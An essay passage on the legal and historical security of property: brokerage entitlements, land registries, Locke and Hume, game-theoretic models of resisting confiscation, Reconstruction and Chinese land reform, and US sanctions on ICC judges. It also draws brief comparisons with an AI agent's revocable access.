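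Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, calls the customer's position a "security entitlement". It combines claims against the broker, who must pass on dividends and follow the customer's orders to sell, with a property interest, which makes it stronger than a deposit. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8-503*, the shares that a broker needs to cover its customers' entitlements don't belong to the broker, and the broker's creditors usually can't claim them. If a broker fails with too few shares of a company, the customers who hold that company's shares divide what there is in proportion to their holdings, and according to the official comment published by the D.C. Council (1997), it makes no difference who bought first.

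The broker can change its record when the customer or a court orders it to. Article 8 requires an investor's creditor to go through the investor's own broker, so a creditor can't have DTC or the company seize the shares instead. This limits who can revoke the investor's ownership, but it gives the broker a lot of practical control.

An investor can also lose a legal right through a mistake further up the chain. When Michael Dell and a private equity firm bought out the computer maker Dell in 2013, shareholders who thought the price too low could ask a court to set a fair one. Delaware law required the registered holder of their shares to stay the same until the deal closed. *Custodial Bank's Technical Failure Results in Dell Stockholders Losing Appraisal Rights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) describes how some investors failed this test because their custodian banks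 had moved the shares from Cede's name into the names of the banks' own nominees. The court held that these investors had lost the right to a fair-price hearing, even though they had owned the shares throughout.

The investors could still collect the buyout price. In Barzel and Allen's terms, one entry in the investors' row fell to zero because of paperwork that others handled. This is a weakness of holding property through intermediaries, though nobody intended to take anything.

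### The house

The description of property as entries in government databases fits English houses best. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, the entry in the register gives the registered owner legal title, even if the transfer behind it was a forgery. HM Land Registry or a court can correct a mistake in the register. But if the correction would harm a registered owner who is in possession of the land, it normally requires that owner's consent, unless the owner helped cause the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or leaving the mistake uncorrected would be unjust. People who lose out because of a mistake can usually claim compensation from the registry.

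In most American counties, by contrast, the county recorder keeps copies of deeds as evidence of ownership. Recording a forged deed doesn't transfer the house. In both countries, an owner locked out by an intruder may need a court to order the intruder out and an officer to enforce the order. In England, squatting in a residential building has been a crime since 2012, so the police can also act against squatters in a home without a court order. A legislature can change any of these rules.

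The harder case is a government that rewrites the register itself. In his exchange with Searle, Smith describes how East German officials between 1945 and 1949 blacked out the old owners' entries or removed the pages, then wrote in new titles. After Germany reunified in 1990, huge numbers of people claimed property. West Germans claimed 80% of the private houses in Kleinmachnow, a small town near Berlin, and on the island of Rügen as many as twelve people claimed the same piece of land. A single house might have three sets of claimants: someone who had bought it from the East German state, someone who had bought it under the Nazis and later fled west, and the family of Jewish owners who had escaped in the 1930s.

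Smith takes such cases to show that a person can count as the owner without being the owner. Searle replies that anyone who says this is applying another standard for ownership, and that people have to accept that standard too. The history partly supports both. Many claims outlasted the records by forty years, but meanwhile the claimants couldn't live in the houses, and a different state then decided which claims to hear. The treaty that reunified Germany let many people recover what the East German state had taken from them, but it left the expropriations of 1945 to 1949 in place. Those owners or their heirs could at most hope for compensation.

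### Permissions that came to resemble property

Whereas Hale and Cohen made property look more like permission, the Yale law professor Charles Reich, in "The New Property" (1964), wanted to give some permissions more of the protection that property has. Reich observed that a growing share of Americans' wealth came from the government, as professional licences, broadcasting channels, subsidies, pensions and welfare. People depended on these as earlier generations had depended on land, but officials often treated them as favours that the government could withdraw on its own terms.

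One of Reich's examples was Ephram Nestor, who had moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid into Social Security for years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his old-age pension. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five to four in *Flemming v Nestor* (1960), reasoning that a worker has no "accrued property rights" in future benefits.

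Ten years later the Court moved towards Reich's position. New York City would stop a person's welfare payments after seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, and offered a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Court held that the city had to give the hearing first, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting. Justice Brennan cited Reich and suggested that welfare might be more like property than a gratuity.

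The protection was narrow. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. In 1996 Congress abolished the federal welfare programme at issue in *Goldberg* and specified that its replacement did not entitle any individual to assistance. Recipients' right to a hearing before a caseworker cut them off did not apply when Congress ended the whole programme.

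Reich's cases suggest that the line between permission and property depends partly on how hard the law makes it to withdraw something. People can also make an AI system's access harder to withdraw. For example, a hospital's contract might require a supplier to give ninety days' notice before switching off a diagnostic system. The right to notice would belong to the hospital, but the system would keep its access longer because of it.

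### Why dependence doesn't mean easy revocation

All these examples support the claim that a person's holdings depend on what other people will do. They don't show that those people can easily stop. English also exists only because people accept it, but no government could make "chair" mean "table" by announcing it. Searle makes the same point about money. If he alone came to believe that his twenty-dollar bill wasn't money, he would "simply" be mistaken. (Why such conventions hold together is a question that Hume tried to answer, and a separate one.)

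Governments can change some accepted facts quickly. In November 2016 India's prime minister announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86% of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. The disruption was severe, and people queued for weeks. But the government didn't try to cancel most of the wealth the notes represented. It let people deposit them, and about 99% of the notes by value came back to the banks.

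The argument from acceptance also applies too widely. A firm can cancel its agent's login only if its engineers and its bank do as it asks, and a minister can seize a house only if clerks and police officers obey. If depending on other people's cooperation makes something a revocable permission, then the power to revoke is one too. Because everything in the comparison depends on cooperation, that dependence can't show that a house is as insecure as a password.

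Relying on the state can also strengthen ownership. In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, the law professor Thomas Merrill argues that Cohen was right to see property and state power as alternative forms of government, but wrong to suggest that more of one means less of the other. People who want strong property rights against strangers will want a good deal of help from the state. A homeowner who can call the police usually has a more secure house than one who has to guard it alone.

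The argument is partly right about individual owners, though. A government can take one person's house without anybody losing their belief in property, as long as it follows a procedure that people recognise, such as a court-ordered sale. The neighbours who respected the old owner's title will then respect the buyer's. General acceptance protects the institution of property much better than it protects any one owner, and it even makes a lawful taking easier. An owner's security therefore depends on how hard the procedure is to use and who controls it.

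### Locke's reply

John Locke argued in the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that property comes before the state. People who gather fruit or clear land make it theirs by mixing their labour with it, and they set up governments largely to protect what they already own. A government that takes property without the consent of the people or their representatives therefore breaks the terms on which people accepted it. If Locke is right, officials are not entitled to change who owns what as they please.

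Murphy and Nagel's critics often start from something like this view. Reason's *Property Wrongs* (2003) accuses them of confusing two claims: that property doesn't exist until a state creates it, and that nobody has a legitimate claim to property until a perfectly just state recognises it. *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* takes a middle position. It argues that taxation as such doesn't infringe people's moral claims, because it can be part of the conventions that define property, but that excessive taxation does, because the moral reasons for having those conventions also set standards for what owners should get.

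There is good evidence for a weaker historical version of Locke's claim. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto, who found that many people in poor countries hold land without deeds. Their neighbours recognise the land as theirs, so a kind of ownership exists without any state record. But these owners can't borrow against the land, because a bank will want official proof. The claim also fits land better than the rest of the running example. Locke thought promises bind people even without a government, so a debt like a bank deposit could perhaps exist before the state, but it is hard to see how shares in a modern limited company could.

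None of this does much to show how long a holding will last. Locke himself wrote that without government, the enjoyment of property is "very uncertain, and constantly exposed to the invasion of others", which is why he thought people needed governments. His argument gives an owner grounds to call a taking wrong. People who believe the argument may resist a taking, and officials who believe it may refuse to carry it out. Their belief could make property last longer whether or not Locke was right.

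Locke's theory wouldn't obviously help an AI system either. He counted "the grass my horse has bit" and the turf a servant has cut as the master's property, which is close to the rule of accession.

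## Why human holdings usually last

David Hume was more interested in why people mostly get to keep their property than in the question Locke had asked fifty years earlier, whether they are entitled to it. In Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume argued that nearly everyone does better when possessions stay with their current holders, and that people learn this from experience. Economists and political scientists have since built models of the idea. These models explain much of the security that owners enjoy, and also how a ruler can take one group's property while other owners do nothing to stop it.

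### Hume's convention

Hume started from what people can take from each other. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and an attacker who injures someone's body doesn't get the use of it. Possessions are different because a thief can carry them off undamaged and there are never enough for everyone.

People solve this with a convention that each person leaves other people's goods alone, provided the others do the same. They don't have to promise anything. Hume compared them to two people rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without discussing it because neither can get anywhere alone. The convention grows slowly, as people repeatedly discover what happens when they break it. Hume thought languages and money arose in the same way, which is close to Searle's view of the twenty-dollar bill.

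The convention also has to settle who gets what. Hume thought people would begin by letting everyone keep what they already had, since people are most attached to what they are used to. Later they would add rules for first occupation, long possession, accession and inheritance. In his view, people need some rule and these come easily to mind, though he didn't claim they were especially fair.

Hume saw that the argument works better for the whole system than for each act. Returning a fortune to a miser may benefit no one else, and a careful thief may gain from one theft without endangering property in general. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume called such a person a "sensible knave" and admitted that reasoning might not persuade them. People also tend to prefer a small gain today to a larger one later. Hume's remedy was government, which gives a few magistrates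 an immediate interest in enforcing the rules. But magistrates can also take property, and they are much harder to resist than a thief.

### Owners who fight and intruders who yield

The biologist John Maynard Smith gave a mathematical version of the convention in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), with animals in place of Hume's rowers. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 10 points, and the loser of a fight is injured and loses 20. A "hawk" always fights. A "dove" never does, so it retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. A "bourgeois" animal fights if it was there first and retreats if it arrived second.

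Now suppose everyone else is bourgeois, each animal is the owner in half its contests, and evenly matched animals each win half their fights.

| Strategy | When it is the owner | When it is the intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 10 (the intruder retreats) | 0 (it retreats) | 5 |
| Hawk | 10 (the intruder retreats) | −5 (an even chance of winning 10 or losing 20) | 2.5 |
| Dove | 5 (the two share) | 0 (it retreats) | 2.5 |

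Once the bourgeois strategy of respecting possession is common, it stays common, because animals that always fight or never fight do worse than animals that follow it. The animals don't need to understand the rule or approve of it.

The result depends on how severe the injury from losing a fight is. If the territory is worth $V$ and the injury is $C$, an intruder who insists on fighting can expect an average payoff of $(V - C)/2$, which is negative only when $C$ is greater than $V$. If the injury in the example is reduced from 20 to 4, a hawk averages 6.5 against the bourgeois animal's 5, and respect for possession breaks down.

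The opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders win, is just as stable in theory, although animals following it would spend their lives swapping territories. In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden argued that a convention spreads if both sides can see at once how it applies. On his account, people so often settle on possession because it is usually obvious who already has a thing.

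Sugden's best example comes from a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, the first person onto a stretch of beach could collect the driftwood and pile it above the tide line. Two stones on top marked the pile as taken, so the collector could go home and fetch the wood later. If the pile was still there after two more high tides, anyone could have it. This form of ownership lasted without a register or police because the villagers knew each other and would have to share the beach again. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out that self-governing villages need the same kind of consensus about land.

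The model in which possessors fight to keep what they hold fits a house better than a bank deposit. A burglar who finds the owner at home will usually leave. A depositor has nothing to guard and relies on other people to respect a claim. A government with an army has little to fear from one householder, however determined, so owners need each other's help to resist it.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

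In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) describes a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can try to take from one group, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. If both resist, the attempt fails and the ruler loses power. If only one resists, the attempt succeeds.

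When a taking succeeds, the victims lose 6 and the ruler gains 3. The other 3 is lost because confiscation disrupts production. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not it succeeds. The table shows the results when the ruler takes only from B, compared with a year in which the ruler takes nothing.

| A's choice | B's choice | Change for A | Change for B | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays passive | Gives in | 0 | −6 | Gains 3 |
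| Stays passive | Resists | 0 | −7 | Gains 3 |
| Resists | Gives in | −1 | −6 | Gains 3 |
| Resists | Resists | −1 | −1 | Loses power |

Group A does better by staying passive, whatever B does. B can work this out, so it gives in and loses 6 rather than resisting alone and losing 7. The ruler's attack on B succeeds, even though the two groups could have stopped it together for a combined loss of 2. Attacking both groups at once would be riskier for the ruler, because each would then have a reason to resist if it expected the other to.

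If the groups expect to face the ruler again, however, A may help B now so that B will help A later. Ignoring the fact that later losses matter less than immediate ones, giving up 1 unit now to avoid losing 6 later is worthwhile if the chance that the ruler will otherwise turn on A is more than one in six. The ruler can raise that threshold by sharing the loot with A. If A receives 1 of the 3 units, helping B means giving up 2 in all, so the chance must be more than one in three.

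Even willing allies need to know when to act. If A thinks the seizure of B's land is a fair punishment for treason, A won't see a violation to resist. Weingast therefore puts great weight on a shared understanding of what counts as a violation. With that understanding, A will also know to act when the ruler attacks B's property, and a ruler who foresees this has a selfish reason to leave both groups alone. Weingast calls such limits "self-enforcing" because they don't need a stronger authority above the ruler.

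Weingast applies the game to England in the 1680s. Charles II rewrote the charters of many towns so that his opponents, the Whigs, would lose their seats in Parliament, and the Tories mostly went along. Charles's brother, James II, then used the same methods against the Tories, and in 1688 leading members of both parties supported the invasion that removed him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed royal acts that both parties would treat as violations in future. Weingast (2005) argues in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions able to bind a government often come out of crises like this one.

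Experiments give reason to doubt that repetition alone will protect anyone. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, had people play a version of Weingast's game for money, with the bribe included. Leaders took from one player and paid off the other at least half the time, even when the same three people played together in every round. If the bribed player helped the victim, the leader made that player the next victim, a tactic that the optimistic version of the theory overlooks. When Cason and Mui hid from leaders which player had resisted in the previous round, bribed players resisted significantly more often.

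Letting the two players send each other private messages also helped a lot. A bribed player's stated intention did more to coordinate resistance than past resistance did. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced individuals with small groups and found the same rates of resistance and taking, and communication again helped. People in a laboratory risk a few dollars, not their homes, so the rates don't carry over to real governments. But the punishment tactic surely does, and it suggests that owners need free speech and some safety in numbers as well as a common interest.

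An owner's protection depends less on how many people benefit from property in general than on how many would see taking that owner's property as a breach. Rich owners face a further difficulty, because they have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline cheats among themselves (Ertürk, 2019, *Elite Collective Agency and the State*).

### England after 1688

A ruler might also respect property without any threat from citizens. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, whereas a "stationary bandit" who expects to stay does better by taking a regular share and protecting the people who produce it. Suppose an estate would pay 10 a year in tax, or yield 40 at once if the ruler seized and sold it. A ruler who expects to last ten years will prefer the tax, but one who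 expects to fall in two will seize the estate. On this argument, the ruler's self-interest protects owners least when the government is insecure, which is when they are likely to need protection.

Rulers have trouble borrowing because lenders know that a ruler may break a peacetime promise during a war. Douglass North and Barry Weingast took up this problem in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). A ruler can try to win trust by keeping promises for a long time, or can accept rules that make them hard to break. In a passage quoted by PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, North and Weingast say they had "very seldom" seen a good record suffice, because the need for money eventually drove rulers to break their agreements.

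The Stuart kings fit that description. Charles I jailed people who refused to make him forced loans, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying the bankers. After 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and met every year, and the Crown soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast argued that lenders responded to these changes. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. Many members of Parliament had lent to the government or had friends who had, so a default would have hurt the people who had to vote for it.

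Critics accept most of these facts but doubt the explanation. If property became secure only after 1688, investors should have accepted a lower return on land from then on. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark used records of rents and land prices going back to 1540 and found no break in returns around 1688. English landowners seem to have felt fairly safe under the Stuarts. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and moved mainly with wars, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden gain in lenders' trust.

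The criticism most relevant to the comparison with delegated access comes from Julian Hoppit's *Compulsion, Compensation and Property Rights in Britain* (2011). Parliament took property more often after 1688 than the Crown had before. It passed thousands of acts that enclosed common land or forced owners to sell to road and canal companies, usually with compensation. The revolution had moved control over revocation from the Crown to Parliament. Large landowners were safer because they sat in Parliament, while a statute could take away the grazing rights of villagers who had no vote.

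North and Weingast's account is probably too strong as history, but the mechanism they describe is plausible, and it fits lenders to the government better than it fits landowners. The mechanism also depends on the constitution lasting. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 ended within about nineteen years.

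### Why forty-nine states leave Alaska alone

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), offers a modern puzzle of the same sort. Leaving out federal property, Alaska's wealth comes to roughly $1 trillion. Taking it is illegal, but the other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't. The main reason, on his account, is that a total confiscation would destroy trust in property everywhere else. Owners in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next, and people would stop working and investing. (Assadi uses the example to argue that AI systems might respect human property for similar reasons, which is a separate question.)

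Some arithmetic supports him. A trillion dollars shared among the other 340 million or so Americans comes to about $2,900 each. American households together own more than $170 trillion, so a fall of about 0.6% in the value of everything else would cancel the gain. Stock markets often fall by more than that in a day on much less alarming news.

A smaller target can take little comfort from the same calculation. If the states confiscated one person's $1 billion, a fall of 0.0006% would cancel the gain, but there might be no fall. That depends on whether other owners think the case resembles their own. Alaskans are citizens under the same constitution as everyone else and have the same kind of deeds and bank accounts, so it is hard to describe a rule that takes their property and leaves Wyoming residents' property safe.

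Governments have often found such a rule when the victims were easier to tell apart from everyone else. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees from Georgia in the 1830s was a damaging mistake because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. That may be right, but white landowners had no reason to fear they would be next, and many profited because Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery. In 1972 Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asian minority ninety days to leave and handed their shops and factories to supporters. The economy suffered badly, as Assadi's argument would predict, but too late to save the owners. Some got property back in the 1990s, under a different government.

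Assadi's other cases fall between these extremes. He notes that neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything from the people they conquered, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. His clearest example of profitable total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the settlers had vastly better technology and shared no legal system with the people they dispossessed. Confiscation seems to have gone furthest where the takers didn't depend on the victims and saw little chance of being treated the same way.

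### Votes, courts, lenders and locked doors

Owners of widely held property have votes to protect them, as well as other people's fear of being next. About 65% of American households own their home, so a party that proposed to confiscate houses would lose badly. Votes protect a holding much less if few people have it, and they can work against it.

A court can't physically stop a government, but when it rules against one, everyone, including officials, knows that a line has been crossed. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer*, that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills at once. Truman gave way because defying the Court would have turned a dispute about steel into one about whether presidents obey the law, which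 he could expect to lose. This is an example of Weingast's shared rule, with the Court deciding what counts as a violation.

A government's need for money protects the people who supply it. If it relies on income and sales taxes, it loses revenue when owners stop investing, and if it borrows every month, it has to worry about what lenders will charge next month. These pressures are weaker on a government funded by oil, because it still has the oil if investors leave.

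Some owners can also leave or send their wealth abroad. Investors can sell shares and move the money in a few days, so a government may hesitate to threaten them. This protects homeowners less, because they can't move their houses. But governments in trouble tend to restrict the movement of money first. When Argentine savers rushed to withdraw their deposits in late 2001, the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week.

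Physical occupation makes a house harder to seize than a bank deposit. An official can block a deposit from a desk, but emptying a house takes officers at the door, and emptying a million houses takes a great many officers. Poland's communist government failed to collectivise most of the country's farmland. Peasants resisted, many collective farms broke up after 1956, and private farmers still held about three-quarters of the land when communism ended in 1989. The state could take over a factory by replacing its managers, and Polish factory owners had lost their property in the 1940s.

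The paying agent gets some of this protection indirectly, since a court that unfreezes the firm's account also restores the agent's use of it. But none of these supports protects the agent from the firm itself. If the firm cancels the agent's login, other owners have no reason to feel threatened, and investors won't leave the country. The agent is then protected only by the disruption that cutting it off would cause, and only until the managers find another way to pay suppliers.

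### What families kept after losing their property

Sometimes all these supports fail, and then what an owner has left matters. Economists have studied this by following families after two of the largest losses of private wealth on record.

Before the American Civil War, the law of the Southern states treated nearly four million people as property, and this property made up about half of all wealth in the South. Emancipation ended the slaveholders' title, without compensation except in the District of Columbia. Buyers hadn't expected this, since prices for enslaved people more than doubled in the 1850s and peaked in the summer of 1860. Slaveholders who judged the security of their holdings by the previous ten years would have been wrong.

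Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. As described in their 2019 working version, they used complete census records to follow hundreds of thousands of household heads through the war, then traced their sons to 1900 and their grandsons to 1940. They identified slaveholding families by linking households directly to the 1860 register of slaveholders and by using surnames common among large slaveholders in a county.

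Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38% for the median white Southern household and by 75% at the 90th percentile. Households with more slaves lost more than equally rich neighbours who had held land, livestock or businesses. Yet Ager and colleagues found that the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with those neighbours' sons by 1900, and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

This comparison is within a region that had become much poorer. When the 2019 version compared Southerners with Northerners who had been equally rich before the war, about 25% of the fathers' losses persisted among their sons in 1900, and about 10% among their grandsons in 1940. Ager and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the South's weak farms and slow industrial growth, which hurt families whether or not they had owned slaves.

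Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited business skill explains much of the sons' recovery. The comparison families had been just as rich, and directing enslaved workers was poor training for bargaining with tenant farmers. The pattern also appears in towns and outside the cotton counties. Family connections are the best-supported explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less, and relatives helped each other into new businesses and office jobs. The researchers couldn't isolate the exact cause, so the effect of these connections hasn't been measured.

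China's communists went further and tried to remove the skills and connections as well. In the land reform around 1950, they took more than two-fifths of the country's farmland from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to poorer families. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, they closed universities and barred many children of the old elite from advancement. *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and co-authors, traces the results using county archives, census data and a modern household survey that asked about grandparents' class labels.

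The policy nearly eliminated differences between the two groups in the generation that grew up under it, but the differences later returned. People whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn 16% more than others and have about 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and co-authors find evidence that families passed on knowledge and attitudes at home, and that networks of relatives survived. The families didn't get their old estates back, so the estates can't explain the grandchildren's advantage.

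In 1832, Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery, so the winners received valuable property by chance. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) found that the winners' sons were no better off than the losers' sons. Titles that came without skills or connections did little for the next generation, while Southern and Chinese families who lost their titles but kept their skills and connections did surprisingly well.

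Legal standing probably matters as much as either. Most slaveholders kept their land after the war, and within a few years they could vote, sue and hold office again. Southern legislatures soon passed laws that gave landlords first claim on a tenant's crop and made it harder for freed workers to leave, which helped planters rebuild. In China, the government removed most of the old class labels in 1979, so the grandchildren of landlords could apply for the same universities and jobs as everyone else.

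Freed people in the South had the opposite experience. In January 1865 General Sherman set aside land along the Atlantic coast for them, and about 40,000 people settled on some 400,000 acres. They farmed it and many expected to own it, but their papers gave them possession without secure title. Within a year President Andrew Johnson had ordered most of the land returned to the former owners. The settlers had effective control of the land and the skill to work it, but they couldn't vote, and few people with power thought the government had to respect their claim.

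These studies can understate the harm confiscation does. They compare group averages, which can hide many families who never recovered, and they leave out the dead. The land reform killed at least several hundred thousand landlords. In the British Cape Colony, a study cited by Ager and colleagues found that slaveholders' sons had shorter lives if their families had received less compensation. Recovery took thirty to eighty years in economies where people still needed the lawyers, managers and clerks that old families were good at producing. Where nobody needs those skills, a family that loses its property has much less to rebuild with.

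Cancelling an AI agent's login doesn't remove its skills either, and the firm can put the same system back to work the next morning. But the agent has no relatives to lend it money, and its skills can get it more access but not legal ownership of anything.

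## How human property is frozen and seized in practice

Emancipation followed a civil war, and China's land reform followed a revolution. At other times, a government that wants to stop someone from using property often freezes it, which is quicker than taking title and easier to undo. The table sets out four well-known cases. The government took title only in the gold case.

| Holder | Who acted, and on what power | How fast | What stopped working | What the holder kept | Remedy |
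|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of the International Criminal Court, from 2025 | The US Secretary of State, under a presidential emergency order | At once in the US; within days for many cards | US accounts, cards, dollar payments, some insurance and online services | Title to the money; some banking in Europe and Canada | A lawsuit, mostly unsuccessful so far |
| Canadian protesters, February 2022 | The cabinet, under an emergency law; police supplied names and banks froze accounts | Within days | Bank accounts and cards | Title, and full use again about a week later | Rulings that the freezes were unlawful, years afterwards |
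| Russia's central bank, from 2022 | The European Union, under its sanctions rules | Four days after the invasion of Ukraine | About €210 billion of reserves | Title, but not the interest | Lawsuits |
| Owners of gold in the US, 1933 | President Roosevelt, under a wartime trading law | Under four weeks | Private ownership of most gold | $20.67 an ounce, and up to $100 in gold coin | Nothing of value |

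### Judges on a sanctions list

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The United States isn't one of its 125 member countries. In November 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the court's efforts to investigate Americans and citizens of US allies. Executive Order 14203 lets the Secretary of State put foreigners on OFAC's sanctions list for taking part in those efforts. Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block property in which a foreign national has an interest, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

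By June 2026 the government had listed eight of the court's eighteen judges. Three of them sued that month, arguing that the sanctions were meant to punish and coerce them, as Psaledakis (2026) reported in *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*. Prost, Bossa and Alapini-Gansou's *Complaint* (2026) describes in detail how the listing affected each of them. These are allegations, but other people on the list have described much the same effects.

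In August 2025, the State Department sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, for joining a March 2020 decision that allowed an investigation into crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged crimes by US personnel. HSBC then froze her account at its Grand Central branch in Manhattan. Solomy Balungi Bossa, from Uganda, lost the use of an account at the United Nations credit union in New York, where she had kept money since 2003. Neither had notice or a chance to respond first, according to *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al*, a case page by the Open Society Justice Initiative, one of the organisations representing Prost.

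The effects soon went beyond American banks. Prost's credit cards stopped working, including those from banks outside the United States. When she tried to pay bills by transfer within Europe, banks rejected or blocked the payments. Reine Alapini-Gansou, from Benin, could no longer use the card from her French bank. Amazon, Google and Expedia limited or cancelled Prost's accounts, and her health insurer refused to pay her claims although she had paid her dues. Middle East Eye reported that a sanctioned judge could no longer send money home through Western Union or use Uber.

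An American who deals with a listed person faces a civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and possibly up to twenty years in prison. The order also lets the Secretary of State list anyone who provides services to a listed person, which gives European banks a reason to refuse that person's payments even when they never touch the United States. A bank may well decide that one customer isn't worth risking its own access to dollars.

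Prost still has title to the money in Manhattan. She also has some banking in parts of Europe and Canada, and uses cash when she travels elsewhere. But her loss was much wider than an AI agent's loss when a firm cancels one of its logins. The agent's other logins still work, while Prost lost services unrelated to the frozen account in several countries.

### A licence to sell one's own flat

The case of Francesca Albanese shows unusually clearly how a freeze affects a home. Albanese, an Italian legal scholar, reports to the United Nations on human rights in the Palestinian territories. The State Department sanctioned her in July 2025, partly for recommending that the International Criminal Court prosecute Israelis and investigate American companies. She and her husband, Massimiliano Cali, own a flat in Washington, which they bought while he worked there for the World Bank.

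According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), OFAC first blocked an attempt to sell the flat. In August 2025 it issued a licence that let Americans maintain or sell the flat on the couple's behalf, but any sale proceeds had to go into a blocked, interest-bearing account. Another licence allowed dealings "ordinarily incident and necessary to" Albanese's role as the parent of her daughter, an American citizen. Officials told the court that they would generally regard Christmas presents as covered, but the judge wrote that a child shouldn't have to hire a lawyer to find out whether she can buy her mother a gift.

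An owner who has to apply for permission to sell her own flat is in much the same position as an AI agent asking for a higher spending limit. Unlike the agent, she would still own the money from the sale. It would collect interest in her name, and she could spend it if the government ever took her off the sanctions list.

The freeze on Albanese's money was harder to get around than the one on her flat. Her American bank removed her from the account she shared with her husband, and several European banks refused to open an account for her. Someone who loses a bank account can normally open another quickly, but not if every bank checks the same sanctions list.

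### Who won in court

Americans who want to work with the ICC have done much better in court than the people on the list. Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis, two American law professors, had advised or supported the office of the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The government hadn't frozen their property, and couldn't have under this part of the order, which allows the Secretary of State to list only foreigners. But once Khan was on the list, they risked prosecution for giving him "services", which the order didn't define.

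They sued in April 2025 and won a permanent injunction in July. In his *Opinion and Order* (2025), the New York federal judge Jesse Furman held that the executive order violated their right to free speech. Because it restricted speech based on content, the government had to meet a very demanding test called strict scrutiny, and it failed. Another federal judge had reached a similar view in January 2021 about an almost identical order from Trump's first term. She pointed out that it banned any speech that benefited the listed officials, even speech unrelated to the investigation that the government objected to.

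Two American human rights advocates won temporary protection from the ICC sanctions in Maine in July 2025. In September 2026 the judge let their main claims go forward (ACLU, *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions*, 2026). In October Judge Furman protected two US-based groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now and Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide, while their case continued. He refused to strike down the whole order (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*). On 23 November he made the groups' protection permanent and widened it (Akram-Boshar, *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*, 2026).

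On the same day, Furman reportedly refused the three ICC judges a preliminary injunction and dismissed all but one of their claims. The dismissed claims included a Fifth Amendment claim over the frozen New York accounts, in which the judges argued that the government had deprived them of property without due process and taken it without compensation.

American law has long made freezes hard for owners to challenge. Courts have generally held that a freeze isn't a taking, because the owner keeps title and may get the money back. This makes a freeze milder than expropriation, but it also makes compensation harder to get. Courts have also let the government freeze assets first and hear objections later, since an owner with advance warning could move the money.

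An owner's constitutional protection also depends on citizenship and location. In *Agency for International Development v Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Property inside the country can improve a foreigner's position. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that an Iranian opposition group was entitled to notice and a hearing, after finding that it had an office in Washington and an interest in a small bank account there. Prost's and Bossa's claim failed even though their accounts were in New York.

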